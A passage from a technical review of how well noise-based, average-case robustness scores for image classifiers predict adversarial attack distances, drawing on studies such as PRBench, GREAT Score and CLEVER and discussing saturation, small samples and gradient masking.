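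The ratio of hardness to attack distance is 125 for model A and 300 for model B. A correlation computed within one model does not reflect this difference. In the example, A's attack distances are twice B's, but B's ratio is 2.4 times A's, so B has the higher hardness. Hardness ranks the two models correctly only if the difference in their ratios does not outweigh the difference in their attack distances.

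The half-space model gives some reason to expect similar ratios across networks, since it predicts the same L2 ratio for all networks with the same input size. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet usually take 224 × 224 images, but Inception-v3 usually takes 299 × 299, which raises the predicted ratio from about 126 to 168. Inception-v3's hardness would then be a third higher than VGG16's at the same L2 attack distance. In the L∞ norm, the ratio also depends on how many pixel values a network relies on, which could easily differ between architectures.

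### How many networks a comparison needs

Five ImageNet networks are too few for a convincing test of ranking. Five networks can be ordered in 120 ways, so two unrelated measures would rank them in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order with a probability of 2 in 120, or 1.7%. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.9 and raises the two-sided p-value to 8.3%, so only a perfect ranking would be significant at the usual 5% level. With four networks, even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 8.3%.

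Closely related networks also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. VGG16 and VGG19 differ by three layers, so a measure that ranks one correctly will probably rank the other close to it.

Each network's average also has an error. Sutton and colleagues found that the standard deviation of attack distances was about three quarters of the mean, so an average over 25 images has a standard error of about 15% of the mean. Testing both networks on the same images removes some of this error, because an image that is easy to attack on one network is often easy to attack on another. Small differences between networks would still be hard to detect.

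### When every network fails

Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is a poor way to compare ordinary networks, because a competent attack defeats nearly all of them on nearly every image. The scores saturate and can no longer separate the models. In Rossolini's tests, 20-step PGD at an L∞ bound of 4/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all four networks. It succeeded slightly more often on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but the gap was only one or two of the 2,000 photographs.

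A useful predictor can look useless when the robustness scores it is compared with are saturated. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) tests a score that predicts a design's robustness from the network's random starting weights, before any training. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of networks that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On 6,466 undefended networks, tau was 0.38 when the attacks could change each pixel value by only a tenth of a brightness level, which means the two measures put about 69% of pairs in the same order. The correlation disappeared under stronger versions of two of the attacks.

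Feng and colleagues attribute this to the near-zero accuracies of models under strong attacks. To check, they built a second collection of 223 adversarially trained networks, which still classify many images correctly under attack, and found a tau of about 0.33. The result supports their explanation, although the second collection also used different architectures. The score still ranked about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, and it doesn't measure average-case robustness.

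Making the attack's task harder spreads out the success rates but can distort the ranking. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tried this with C&W, which can require the target label to outscore every other label by a set margin. With a margin of 40, the attack almost always failed on the small network MobileNet-0.50-160, even though it was among the easiest networks to fool with small perturbations. Networks produce raw scores on different scales, so the same margin is harder to reach on some than on others.

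Accuracy at a fixed ε can hide differences between undefended networks. Two networks can both fail on every image at ε = 1 even though one needs perturbations twice as large as the other. To compare undefended networks, a tester should therefore search for the smallest successful perturbation on each image and compare the average sizes.

Noise tests at a small fixed bound have the opposite difficulty, with scores bunched near 100%, and searching for ε_Hard is the equivalent remedy.

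### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su and colleagues compared distances for 18 networks from seven families, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception. They used 1,000 validation photographs, leaving out those that a network already misclassified. They measured L2 distances with C&W and L∞ distances with I-FGSM, which is closely related to PGD. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. They also computed CLEVER, an attack-independent score, on 100 of the photographs. It estimates a lower bound on ε_min from how steeply the network's output changes near an image.

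Networks from the same family had similar robustness regardless of depth or size. The 18 networks fall into seven clusters, so the comparison provides closer to seven independent cases than 18.

The attacks and CLEVER rank the families in broadly the same order, at least for some of the networks. Su and colleagues singled out six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness: AlexNet (from 2012), VGG16, VGG19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. Lines fitted to these six show robustness falling as accuracy rises, for both attacks and for CLEVER. AlexNet is the most robust and NASNet the least, and the VGG networks are more robust than ResNet-152.

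But the way Su and colleagues chose the six networks almost guarantees this agreement. The six are meant to form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. The more accurate of any two networks on a frontier must be the less robust, so any measure with the same six on its frontier must put them in the same order. The remaining 12 networks, which include all the DenseNets, would provide a fairer test, but their values appear only in plots, without the numbers needed for a rank correlation. The one example the text gives outside the six is that MobileNet-0.50-160 was more vulnerable than AlexNet on every measure.

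CLEVER scores and C&W attack distances rank the models similarly, but they change by different amounts. Along the fitted lines, the C&W distance falls by at least three quarters from AlexNet to NASNet, while the CLEVER score falls by only about half. For Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet, the fitted CLEVER score is larger than the fitted attack distance, which is impossible for a true lower bound measured on the same images.

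Comparing CLEVER with the C&W attack gives at best indirect evidence about average-case robustness. CLEVER samples points near an image, but it uses the gradients there to estimate a worst case instead of counting errors. Even a perfect match between the two wouldn't show that counting errors under noise ranks networks correctly.

### VGG and ResNet change places

Studies disagree about the attack results that hardness would have to match. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) found in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* that more accurate networks took larger perturbations to fool, the reverse of what Su and colleagues reported two years later. Rozsa's team tested eight networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that all eight classified correctly. For one picture of a tiger shark, their attack needed an L2 perturbation of about 0.06 on VGG-16 and 0.65 on ResNet-152, with pixel values scaled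 from 0 to 1.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks that compute a direction once and then move the image along it until the label changes. If a network's gradient changes direction quickly, such an attack may move the image much further than necessary. They also accepted any wrong label or aimed for the second most likely one, while Su and colleagues aimed for a random label. A network could have one wrong label close to an image and most of the others far away, which would make it look fragile in the first study and robust in the second. Finally, Rozsa and colleagues used training images, while Su and colleagues used validation images.

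Image size also affects the ranking. Su and colleagues divided L2 distances by the number of pixels to make networks with different input sizes comparable. But if every pixel value changes by the same amount, the L2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so dividing by the full number makes networks that take larger images look less robust. Suppose VGG16 took 224 × 224 images and ResNet-152 took 299 × 299, as the ResNet-152 version in the software library they cite normally does. Their fitted line then puts VGG16 about 60% ahead of ResNet-152 on this measure. Dividing by the square root cuts the lead to about 20%, and with no division the two networks are roughly level.

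This correction doesn't apply to L∞, where VGG16 is still about 40% ahead on the fitted line, so input size can't explain all of the conflict with the earlier study. If a tester found that hardness ranked ResNet above VGG, one study would support that ranking and another would contradict it.

Rossolini's results side with Rozsa and colleagues. At an L2 bound of 1, his success rates leave some room to compare the networks:

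| Network | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | Errors under noise shifted towards the 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 5.3% |
| WideResNet-101 | 92.0% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| ViT-B | 55.0% | 86.6% | 3.0% |

VGG-16 is the most vulnerable and ViT-B the least, both to the attack and to the shifted noise. Rossolini found the same order on both measures for all six attacks tried at this bound, except for a tie under 20-step PGD. A supporter of average-case testing could reasonably find this encouraging, particularly because the models include a vision transformer.

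The six matching rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all concern the same four networks, and four are too few for statistical significance. The noise is also biased towards a direction that each attack found, so the two measures aren't independent, and a tester can't compute this kind of noise score without running an attack. VGG-16 is the oldest of the four designs and ViT-B the newest, so any property that improved steadily over those years would produce the same ranking.

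None of these studies measured adversarial hardness. Measuring it on 25 images takes up to a day and a half per network, so the 18 networks that Su and colleagues tested would take only about a month on one GPU, or somewhat longer if the slower networks need more time. Comparing each network's average hardness with its average C&W distance on the same images would directly test the advice to use hardness as a proxy.

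### Noise and attacks in PRBench

The largest comparison of noise scores and attack results comes from *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PRBench benchmark. It covers 222 trained models across seven image datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. For each test image, the researchers drew 100 random perturbations within several L∞ bounds. They also ran PGD with 10 and 20 steps, C&W and AutoAttack.

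Their results on CIFAR-10 include five vision transformers. The three ViT models differ mainly in size, and the two DeiT models are versions designed to learn from less data. The noise scores below are for uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value.

| Architecture | Undefended, AutoAttack | Undefended, noise | PGD-trained, AutoAttack | PGD-trained, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0% | 65.3% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
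| ResNet-18 | 0% | 61.7% | 46.3% | 96.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0% | 67.6% | 46.7% | 96.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0% | 80.7% | 42.7% | 97.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 0% | 88.8% | 41.9% | 97.8% |
| ViT-Small | 0% | 89.7% | 38.5% | 98.1% |
| ViT-Base | 0% | 87.5% | 42.6% | 97.8% |
| ViT-Large | 0% | 92.1% | 43.1% | 98.3% |

Saturation is complete among the undefended networks. AutoAttack defeats all eight on every image, while their noise scores range from 62% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed bound, so their results can't show whether the differences in noise scores reflect real differences in attack distance.

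PGD training raises the networks' scores from near the minimum, and the best type of architecture then depends on the measure. All five transformers beat all three convolutional networks under noise, but two of the convolutional networks, WideResNet and ResNet-18, come first and second under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the two measures across the eight PGD-trained networks is −0.48. Chance could easily produce a coefficient of that size with so few networks, but the result doesn't support the idea that networks that do better under noise also do better under attack.

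The transformers started from weights already trained on other images, while the convolutional networks were trained from scratch. This advantage may explain some of the transformers' lead under noise, but it doesn't explain why most of them fall behind the two ResNets under attack.

Comparing training methods within one architecture removes that complication. The Spearman coefficients below are calculated from the published AutoAttack results and noise scores, again for noise of up to 0.1. ImageNet-50 is a 50-category subset of ImageNet with 224 × 224 pixel images.

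| Networks compared | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all training methods | 10 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples | 7 | −0.68 |
| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples | 7 | −0.39 |
| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples | 7 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-50, trained on adversarial examples | 6 | −0.49 |

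The first two rows use the same architecture and images. The correlation is positive when the list includes three networks trained without adversarial examples, because those three do worst on both measures, but it is negative without them. Noise scores separated the defended networks from the undefended ones but did not rank the defended ones correctly.

None of the four negative coefficients is individually significant, and they are not independent, because the same training methods appear in each row. The noise scores are also very close together. Those of the seven defended ResNet-18s range only from 95.2% to 97.0%, so chance differences in training could change their order. A tester would still be unwise to choose between such networks by their noise scores.

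PRBench's attack scores, unlike its noise scores, include images that the network mislabels from the start. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement between the scores, which grows when both treat those images the same way. For the seven ResNet-18s, the coefficient becomes about −0.86 if both scores exclude the images and about −0.79 if both include them.

On ImageNet-50, whether the defended networks appear more robust to noise than the undefended one depends on which images are counted. Under noise of up to 0.1, the undefended ResNet-18 keeps the right label on 91.0% of the images it first classified correctly. The six networks trained on adversarial examples keep it on between 92.5% and 95.6%, so they all appear more robust. But the undefended network classified many more images correctly to begin with. When every image is counted, it labels about 73% correctly under noise, and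 the best of the six labels only about 67%. Plain accuracy under noise therefore ranks the undefended network first, even though AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0% and leaves the others with between 25% and 32%.

Adversarial training does usually improve both kinds of robustness, but this is an average effect of the training method and doesn't mean that the noise score predicts attack results.

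PRBench tests noise only at fixed bounds, as defenders of hardness can fairly point out. A distance such as ε_Hard would separate networks whose noise scores all lie near 97%. It might also rank them better, but no result in PRBench shows this.

### A leaderboard without attacks

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, tested an attack-independent score on the very task that Baluta and colleagues left out, ranking models. Their score needs only black-box access, provided the model returns its confidence in each label. For one image x with correct label c, it is

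g(x) = √(π/2) · max( f_c(x) − max f_k(x), 0 ),

where f_k(x) is the model's confidence in label k, between 0 and 1, and the inner maximum covers every label except c. The score is zero if the model gets the image wrong and rises with its lead over the strongest wrong label. A generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training data, supplies 500 images, and the model's GREAT Score is the mean of g over them.

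GREAT Score averages over images but not over perturbations. It runs the classifier once on each image, without noise. It therefore doesn't measure average-case robustness as PROVERO and PRBench use the term, and its success or failure is only indirect evidence about noise tests.

Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the mean minimum adversarial distance in L2. For an ordinary network, the bound can't hold without a further assumption about how smoothly the network's outputs change. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 100 before they become confidences doesn't move any decision boundary, so attack distances stay the same. But the confidences move towards 0 or 1, and g moves towards its maximum of 1.25 on every correctly classified image.

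The error could be large for undefended networks. Suppose ResNet-50 gives the correct label 95% confidence and the runner-up 2%. Then g is 1.17, which would mean no adversarial example exists within that distance. Yet Rossolini's PGD attack, limited to a distance of 1, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of photographs. Li and colleagues' ranking test avoided this problem because it included only models with some robustness to AutoAttack.

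The GREAT Score paper's main test covers 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The table gives the Spearman correlation between GREAT Score and three attack-based measures, before and after a calibration step. The last row is calculated from the paper's published values for each model.

| Attack-based measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
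| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| AutoAttack accuracy on the generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Mean C&W distance on the generated images | 0.38 | 0.77 |

Before calibration, only the correlation with RobustBench is clearly better than chance. Recalculating the first two rows from the individual scores in the paper gives 0.62 and 0.32, slightly lower than the published coefficients. With either set of coefficients, the uncalibrated score helps somewhat to predict the leaderboard, but much less to predict how far an attack must move the same generated images.

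Calibration raises the coefficients by using attack results. Li and colleagues ran C&W on every generated image for every model. They then adjusted the temperature, a number that rescales a network's raw scores before they become confidences, to make the models' ranking agree as closely as possible with the C&W distances. The calibrated score is therefore no longer attack-independent. They also computed the coefficient of 0.90 on the same 17 models they used to choose the temperature, so it may overstate how well the method would rank new ones.

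Still, we shouldn't expect a perfect correlation, because attack-based rankings don't fully agree with one another. AutoAttack's ranking of the 17 models on generated images has a correlation of only 0.73 with the leaderboard, which uses real test images. On real CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack's rankings at L2 bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.95. For ImageNet models, rankings from random subsets of 10,000 test images had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 50,000. A score that reached 0.9 without using attacks would agree with the leaderboard about as closely as rankings produced by some changes to the leaderboard's own test set.

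The ImageNet test of GREAT Score has only five models, all with some robustness to attack. The score's rank correlation with RobustBench is 0.8 (two-sided p = 0.13). Two pairs of neighbouring models are in the opposite order to RobustBench's ranking, though Li and colleagues describe the alignment as almost perfect.

The uncalibrated score's strongest advantage is its speed. It took between 1/2,000 and 1/800 of the time that AutoAttack needed on the same images. Li and colleagues also applied it to six online services that identify gender from photographs of faces and give outsiders no access to gradients. They checked the results with an attack on only one of the six, comparing groups of faces such as old and young. That test again compares images within one model, so it doesn't show whether the score ranks the six services correctly.

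## How training methods and defences change the relation

A noise score could predict attack results on ordinary networks but fail to do so once developers try to improve robustness to either noise or attacks. The score remains a fair guide if a training method raises noise tolerance and attack distance in proportion. If the method mostly raises one of them, their ratio changes, and a tester can't use noise alone to compare networks trained in different ways.

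### Training on noise and training on attacks

Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary one, one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD attacks, and one trained on noisy images. For the third, they added Gaussian noise to every training image, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. They measured the noise level that causes 1% errors and the L2 distance at which PGD finds an error, as in their test of the half-space model.

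Noise training and adversarial training both raised average noise tolerance and average attack distance, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on attack distance. A tester who ranked the two networks by noise tolerance would choose the noise-trained one, even though an attacker has to change images more to fool the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the half-space model, with errors further away than the model would predict from its noise tolerance.

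Training on noise raised accuracy on some kinds of corruption and lowered it on others. The group tested a network trained on milder noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Its accuracy under speckle noise was 91.1%, compared with 62.8% for the ordinary network and 81.8% for the adversarially trained one. It also did better than the ordinary network on several corruptions that are not noise, such as glass blur (79.6% against 51.1%). But its accuracy under a change of contrast was only 58.9%, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network and 77.0% for the adversarially trained one.

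Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to test, because nobody had released a robust one by 2019. They trained an Inception-v3 on noisy images, and its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise but fell from 45.2% to 39.0% under changed contrast.

The PRBench results of Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that noise training helps against attacks. Training a ResNet-18 on uniform noise raised its score under noise of up to 0.1 from 61.7% to 82.3%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 0%. The findings probably conflict because the studies used different measures. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, which can grow gradually, whereas accuracy at a fixed bound stays at zero until the nearest errors move beyond that bound. Noise training moves the errors farther away, but not far enough for the model to withstand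 a standard attack.

PRBench also reports that adversarial training beats noise training under noise, by 96.6% to 92.1% when the training noise is Gaussian. This ranking depends on scoring only the images that a network labels correctly without noise. Across all images, the noise-trained network labels about 86% correctly and the adversarially trained one about 81%, which fits the earlier result.

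### Robustness by thresholding

On handwritten digits, adversarial training can make a network more resistant to attacks but less tolerant of noise. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Ford and colleagues found that this network labelled 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network labelled 96.9% correctly. Under pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, the adversarially trained network scored 27.5% and the ordinary one 81.4%. The two networks were almost equally accurate on clean digits.

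This is probably because the network learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1, so if the cut-off is 0.5, an attacker who can shift every pixel by up to 0.3 can't push those pixels across it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit, and about 5% of its values are large enough to turn a black pixel white.

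Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so a large ImageNet classifier could not use simple thresholding without losing most of the picture. This weakens the evidence from PROVERO, because 33 of the 38 networks in that experiment classify digits. The lowest correlation between hardness and C&W distance, 0.386, came from a digit network whose name refers to DiffAI, a method of training for provable robustness. Robust training is an obvious possible explanation, though a single network could be an outlier for many reasons.

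### Selective units

The two measures can also separate when a developer changes something else. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, varied how far the units inside a network specialise in particular classes. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean response to its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean response to all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

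They subtracted α times the network's mean selectivity from the training loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. For each α, they trained 20 copies of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 categories. They repeated the experiment with five copies of a ResNet-50 and 20 of a small ResNet for CIFAR-10.

The average-case test used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and changes of brightness, at five levels of severity. With α = −2, the ResNet-18's mean accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17.0%, and it improved on all 15 kinds. But the less selective networks did worse against both the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, once the perturbations were large enough to outweigh differences in clean accuracy. The paper shows the attack results only as curves, so the sizes of the two effects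 are hard to compare.

Training for either kind of robustness shifted selectivity in the direction associated with that kind. PGD training made units more selective, while AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered images, made them less selective. Less selective networks also had larger gradients, so a small change to the image could change their scores more. This helps an attacker, who can choose the direction in which the scores change fastest, but matters much less for a corruption that does not depend on the gradient.

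The attack evidence has some weaknesses. PGD moved in steps of only 0.0001 per pixel value. With 40 steps, the number used in another part of the paper, it could shift a value by at most 0.004 from its starting point, although the stated bound was 0.063. FGSM doesn't have this problem and produced the same ordering. To check for gradient masking, adversarial examples created on ordinary networks were also tested on the others. The more selective networks were still more robust to strong perturbations, so masking can't explain the whole effect.

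This experiment shows that an ordinary design choice can improve a broad average-case score while making a network easier to attack. The 3.5-point gain is modest, but differences of that size decide many comparisons between networks. The experiment doesn't test adversarial hardness directly, because corruptions such as blur are not random points in a small ball.

### Training for the average case

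Probabilistic Adversarial Training, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, aims to raise average-case robustness. Its theory rests on the guarantee that a low average training loss limits the error rate. The loss is minus the logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. The network can mislabel an image only if that confidence is at most one half, so every error has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the average loss over noisy copies of an image is 0.07, the network can mislabel at most about 10% of those copies.

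Zhang and colleagues describe their goal as pushing two probability distributions apart. One describes likely perturbations, and the other gives more weight to images where the network's loss is high. The quantity they maximise equals a constant minus a multiple of the average loss under Gaussian noise, so in theory the method has the same objective as plain noise training. That objective does not limit how close the nearest error can be to the original image.

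The practical version is closer to adversarial training. For each image in a batch, it:

1. Starts from a random picture and repeatedly adds a little noise, then moves the picture towards higher loss and back towards the original image.
2. Gives the resulting example a weight proportional to exp(−β · loss), so that more extreme examples count for less.
3. Updates the network to reduce the weighted loss over the batch.

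The table compares this method with PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The noise columns use a perturbation size of 0.2.

| Images and network | PGD attack: PGD training | PGD attack: new method | Noise: PGD training | Noise: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.8% | 32.5% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50 | 46.5% | 31.9% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
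| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.5% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 59.0% | 67.1% |

The noise score rises and accuracy under attack falls in all four cases. Both methods still do far better than no defence, since the undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scores 0% under PGD and 16.4% under noise. A tester could therefore use the noise score to tell a defended network from an undefended one, but using it to choose between the two defences would select the more vulnerable network every time.

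The way the method generates its examples is a more likely cause of the loss of attack robustness than the weights, to which Zhang and colleagues attribute it. In their own ablation, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still scores only 32.2% under PGD without the weights. The suggested β is also just 0.001, so an example with a loss of 10 counts only 1% less than one with no loss.

### Noise tests of failed defences

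A noise test can help expose defences that rely on gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken. Some reduced the number of shades in the picture, compressed it as a JPEG or smoothed it before classifying it. Others moved pixels around, removed noise with a second network, or randomly resized and padded the picture.

None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If they had moved the errors further from the inputs, noise should have caused fewer mistakes, at least where the boundary is nearly flat. Ford and colleagues argue that the developers could have used this test to discover the problem. It would have taken very little effort, whereas breaking a defence can require designing a new attack for it.

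Neither passing nor failing the noise test is conclusive, though. The MNIST network that thresholds its input would fail despite real resistance to L∞ attacks. Networks trained on FGSM examples in the experiments on Probabilistic Adversarial Training would pass. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training raised a ResNet-18's score under noise of size 0.1 from 49.8% to 88.9%, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.01%. The errors may have moved outwards a little, but the high noise score did not mean that the network was robust at PGD's bound.

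Training on one-step attacks is a known cause of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites the explanation that such training can produce a network whose loss is no longer approximately linear, so a single step along the gradient fails to find inputs that the network misclassifies. The paper proposes measuring how strongly a network masks its gradients, rather than only whether it does.

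Training for average-case robustness may produce masking too. In PRBench, a ResNet-18 trained with Robey and colleagues' method kept 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0% under C&W and AutoAttack. Such a large difference suggests that PGD missed errors. The network's noise score was 78.6%, well above an undefended network's 61.7%, so a noise test wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

### CLEVER and masked gradients

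Gradient masking can also mislead scores that involve no attack, such as CLEVER, the slope-based score that Su and colleagues computed for their ImageNet networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the margin

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

the lead of the correct label c over another label j in the network's raw scores. An attacker aiming for label j has to bring this margin down to zero. If the margin never falls by more than L per unit of distance, the attacker must move the image by at least g(x)/L. With a margin of 6 and a steepest slope of 20, no error with label j can be closer than 0.3.

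The difficulty is finding the steepest slope, since nobody can check every point near the image. CLEVER estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, with a radius of 5 in the experiments.
2. Compute the length of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 largest values. This is a curve from extreme value theory, which studies the maxima of random samples, and it has a fixed upper end.
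5. Take the upper end as the estimate of L, and divide the margin by it. If the result is above 5, return 5.

A batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, so the full procedure takes about 42 minutes for one image and one target label. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

For three ImageNet networks, the scores were on average below the distances found by the C&W attack, as a lower bound should be. With a randomly chosen target label, ResNet-50 had a mean score of 0.30 and a mean attack distance of 0.65. For Inception-v3, the figures were 0.47 and 0.60. But on 15% to 25% of Inception-v3 images, depending on the target, C&W found a misclassified input at a distance smaller than the score, so the score was too high on those images.

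Like noise tests, the slope estimate can miss directions in which the classifier is vulnerable. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so nearly every sampled point is about 5 from the image in a random direction. An attacker moves the image only about 0.6, but straight towards an error. If the slope is unusually steep along that route, the samples may show no sign of it, and extreme value theory can't then recover it.

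Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how badly this can go wrong. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ⌈255x⌉ / 255.

Rounding every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels hardly changes the picture. But the output is flat between the steps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. The CLEVER robustness metric would measure a slope of zero and return its maximum score.

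CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. These satisfy the theory, and if they are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients by accident. Since "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", a user would then get a high score without any warning.

Weng and colleagues' own results for a digit network support his concern. One defence they tested was the bounded ReLU, which caps a unit's output at a fixed value. The table gives mean L2 values for each choice of target label.

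| Target label | C&W distance, ordinary | C&W distance, bounded | CLEVER, ordinary | CLEVER, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 2.38 | 2.35 | 1.26 | 3.31 |
| Random | 2.01 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 2.57 |
| Second most likely | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The defence raised the CLEVER score in every row, while the C&W attack needed slightly smaller changes than it did without the defence. With the defence, the mean score was higher than the mean attack distance, which is impossible for a true lower bound on the same images. A plausible cause is that a unit at its limit passes no gradient, so the slopes look gentler than they are. Weng and colleagues nevertheless took the higher scores as a sign that the defence had worked.

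Weng, Zhang and colleagues answered Goodfellow later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that CLEVER is a white-box tool for a network's own designers, who know whether a staircase function comes before it. The designers can run the image through the staircase as usual, then compute the gradient as if the staircase had left the image unchanged. Attackers had already used this technique, known as backward pass differentiable approximation, to break such defences. They also say that CLEVER uses the network's raw output scores, which avoids one common kind of vanishing gradient, and samples widely enough to escape small regions where gradients are masked.

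They tested the technique on 100 ImageNet photographs with DenseNet-121. For a random target label, the mean CLEVER score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 after reducing each colour channel to 3 bits and 0.278 after JPEG compression. CLEVER therefore did not indicate that either of these ineffective defences made the model more robust.

The reply works for a defence that the tester knows about and can bypass, but it doesn't solve silent failure, because the tester can't bypass masking they haven't noticed. It also makes the score less independent of attacks, since the tester has to adapt the score to each defence much as an attacker would adapt an attack.

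Sampling outputs avoids this problem. PROVERO uses only the labels of random points, and Goodfellow's staircase shifts each pixel value by less than 0.004, so it should barely change the density of errors. Reducing the number of shades is a coarser version of the same staircase, and Ford and colleagues found that it didn't improve robustness to noise. Their test and the corrected CLEVER score led to the same conclusion about this defence, but the noise test required no knowledge of the defence.

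### Training towards the score

Developers can raise a noise score by training on noise, though not by masking gradients. In PRBench, each pass through the data took 3 seconds when training on uniform noise, the same as ordinary training, and 30 seconds with PGD training. A developer judged only on the score under noise of up to 0.1 could gain about 20 points with almost no extra training time and still have a network that misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. Even developers who already use adversarial training could raise the noise score in a way that lowers attack robustness, as Probabilistic Adversarial Training does.

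A noise score is most useful for comparing networks that were trained the same way and not selected for their performance under noise. Even then, a difference in a property such as selectivity could make the comparison misleading. When the training differs, a higher score may only mean that one network was trained with more noise. Testers should ask how the networks were trained and selected before comparing them. If developers optimised the score, testers should treat it as evidence about noise alone until a strong attack confirms the improvement.

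A low score for average-case robustness is harder to dismiss than a high one. If a new defence for photographs seems to stop attacks but adds no tolerance to noise, gradient masking is a likely explanation, and its developers should look for a stronger attack before claiming success.

The warning about training on noise does not apply to randomised smoothing, because a more consistent vote across noisy copies of an image gives a larger guaranteed radius. Developers can therefore train freely for the average-case score, provided that they deploy the smoothed classifier.

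## How attack strength and the sampling threshold affect the correlation

Hardness and the distance found by an attack are both estimates. An attack can miss the nearest error and find one farther away, and hardness depends on the threshold θ the tester chooses. The correlation between them, 0.73 for VGG19 and 0.49 for Inception-v3, could therefore be low even if hardness were a good guide to ε_min.

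### What measurement error does to a correlation

An attack that overshoots by the same 20% on every image leaves the correlation unchanged. The harm comes from overshooting by 5% on one image and 80% on the next. The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank coefficient is named, published a formula for this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

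The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between images that reflects real differences rather than error. Suppose the true correlation between hardness and ε_min is 0.90, the measure of hardness has a reliability of 0.99, and the attack's estimate of ε_min has a reliability of 0.80. The tester will then observe a correlation of about 0.90 × √(0.99 × 0.80) = 0.80.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. This is only roughly true here, because attacks err in one direction and may miss the same failures that random sampling misses. Such shared errors would raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

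Both attacks that Baluta and colleagues ran could have added error that weakens the correlation. They ran PGD at 30 values of ε per image, so each distance was rounded up to the next value tested. This rounding hardly matters if the images' distances were spread over all 30 values, but it would multiply the correlation by about 0.94 if they all fell within three neighbouring values. C&W ran for a fixed number of iterations, so it could have overestimated the distance by more on images where the search converges slowly.

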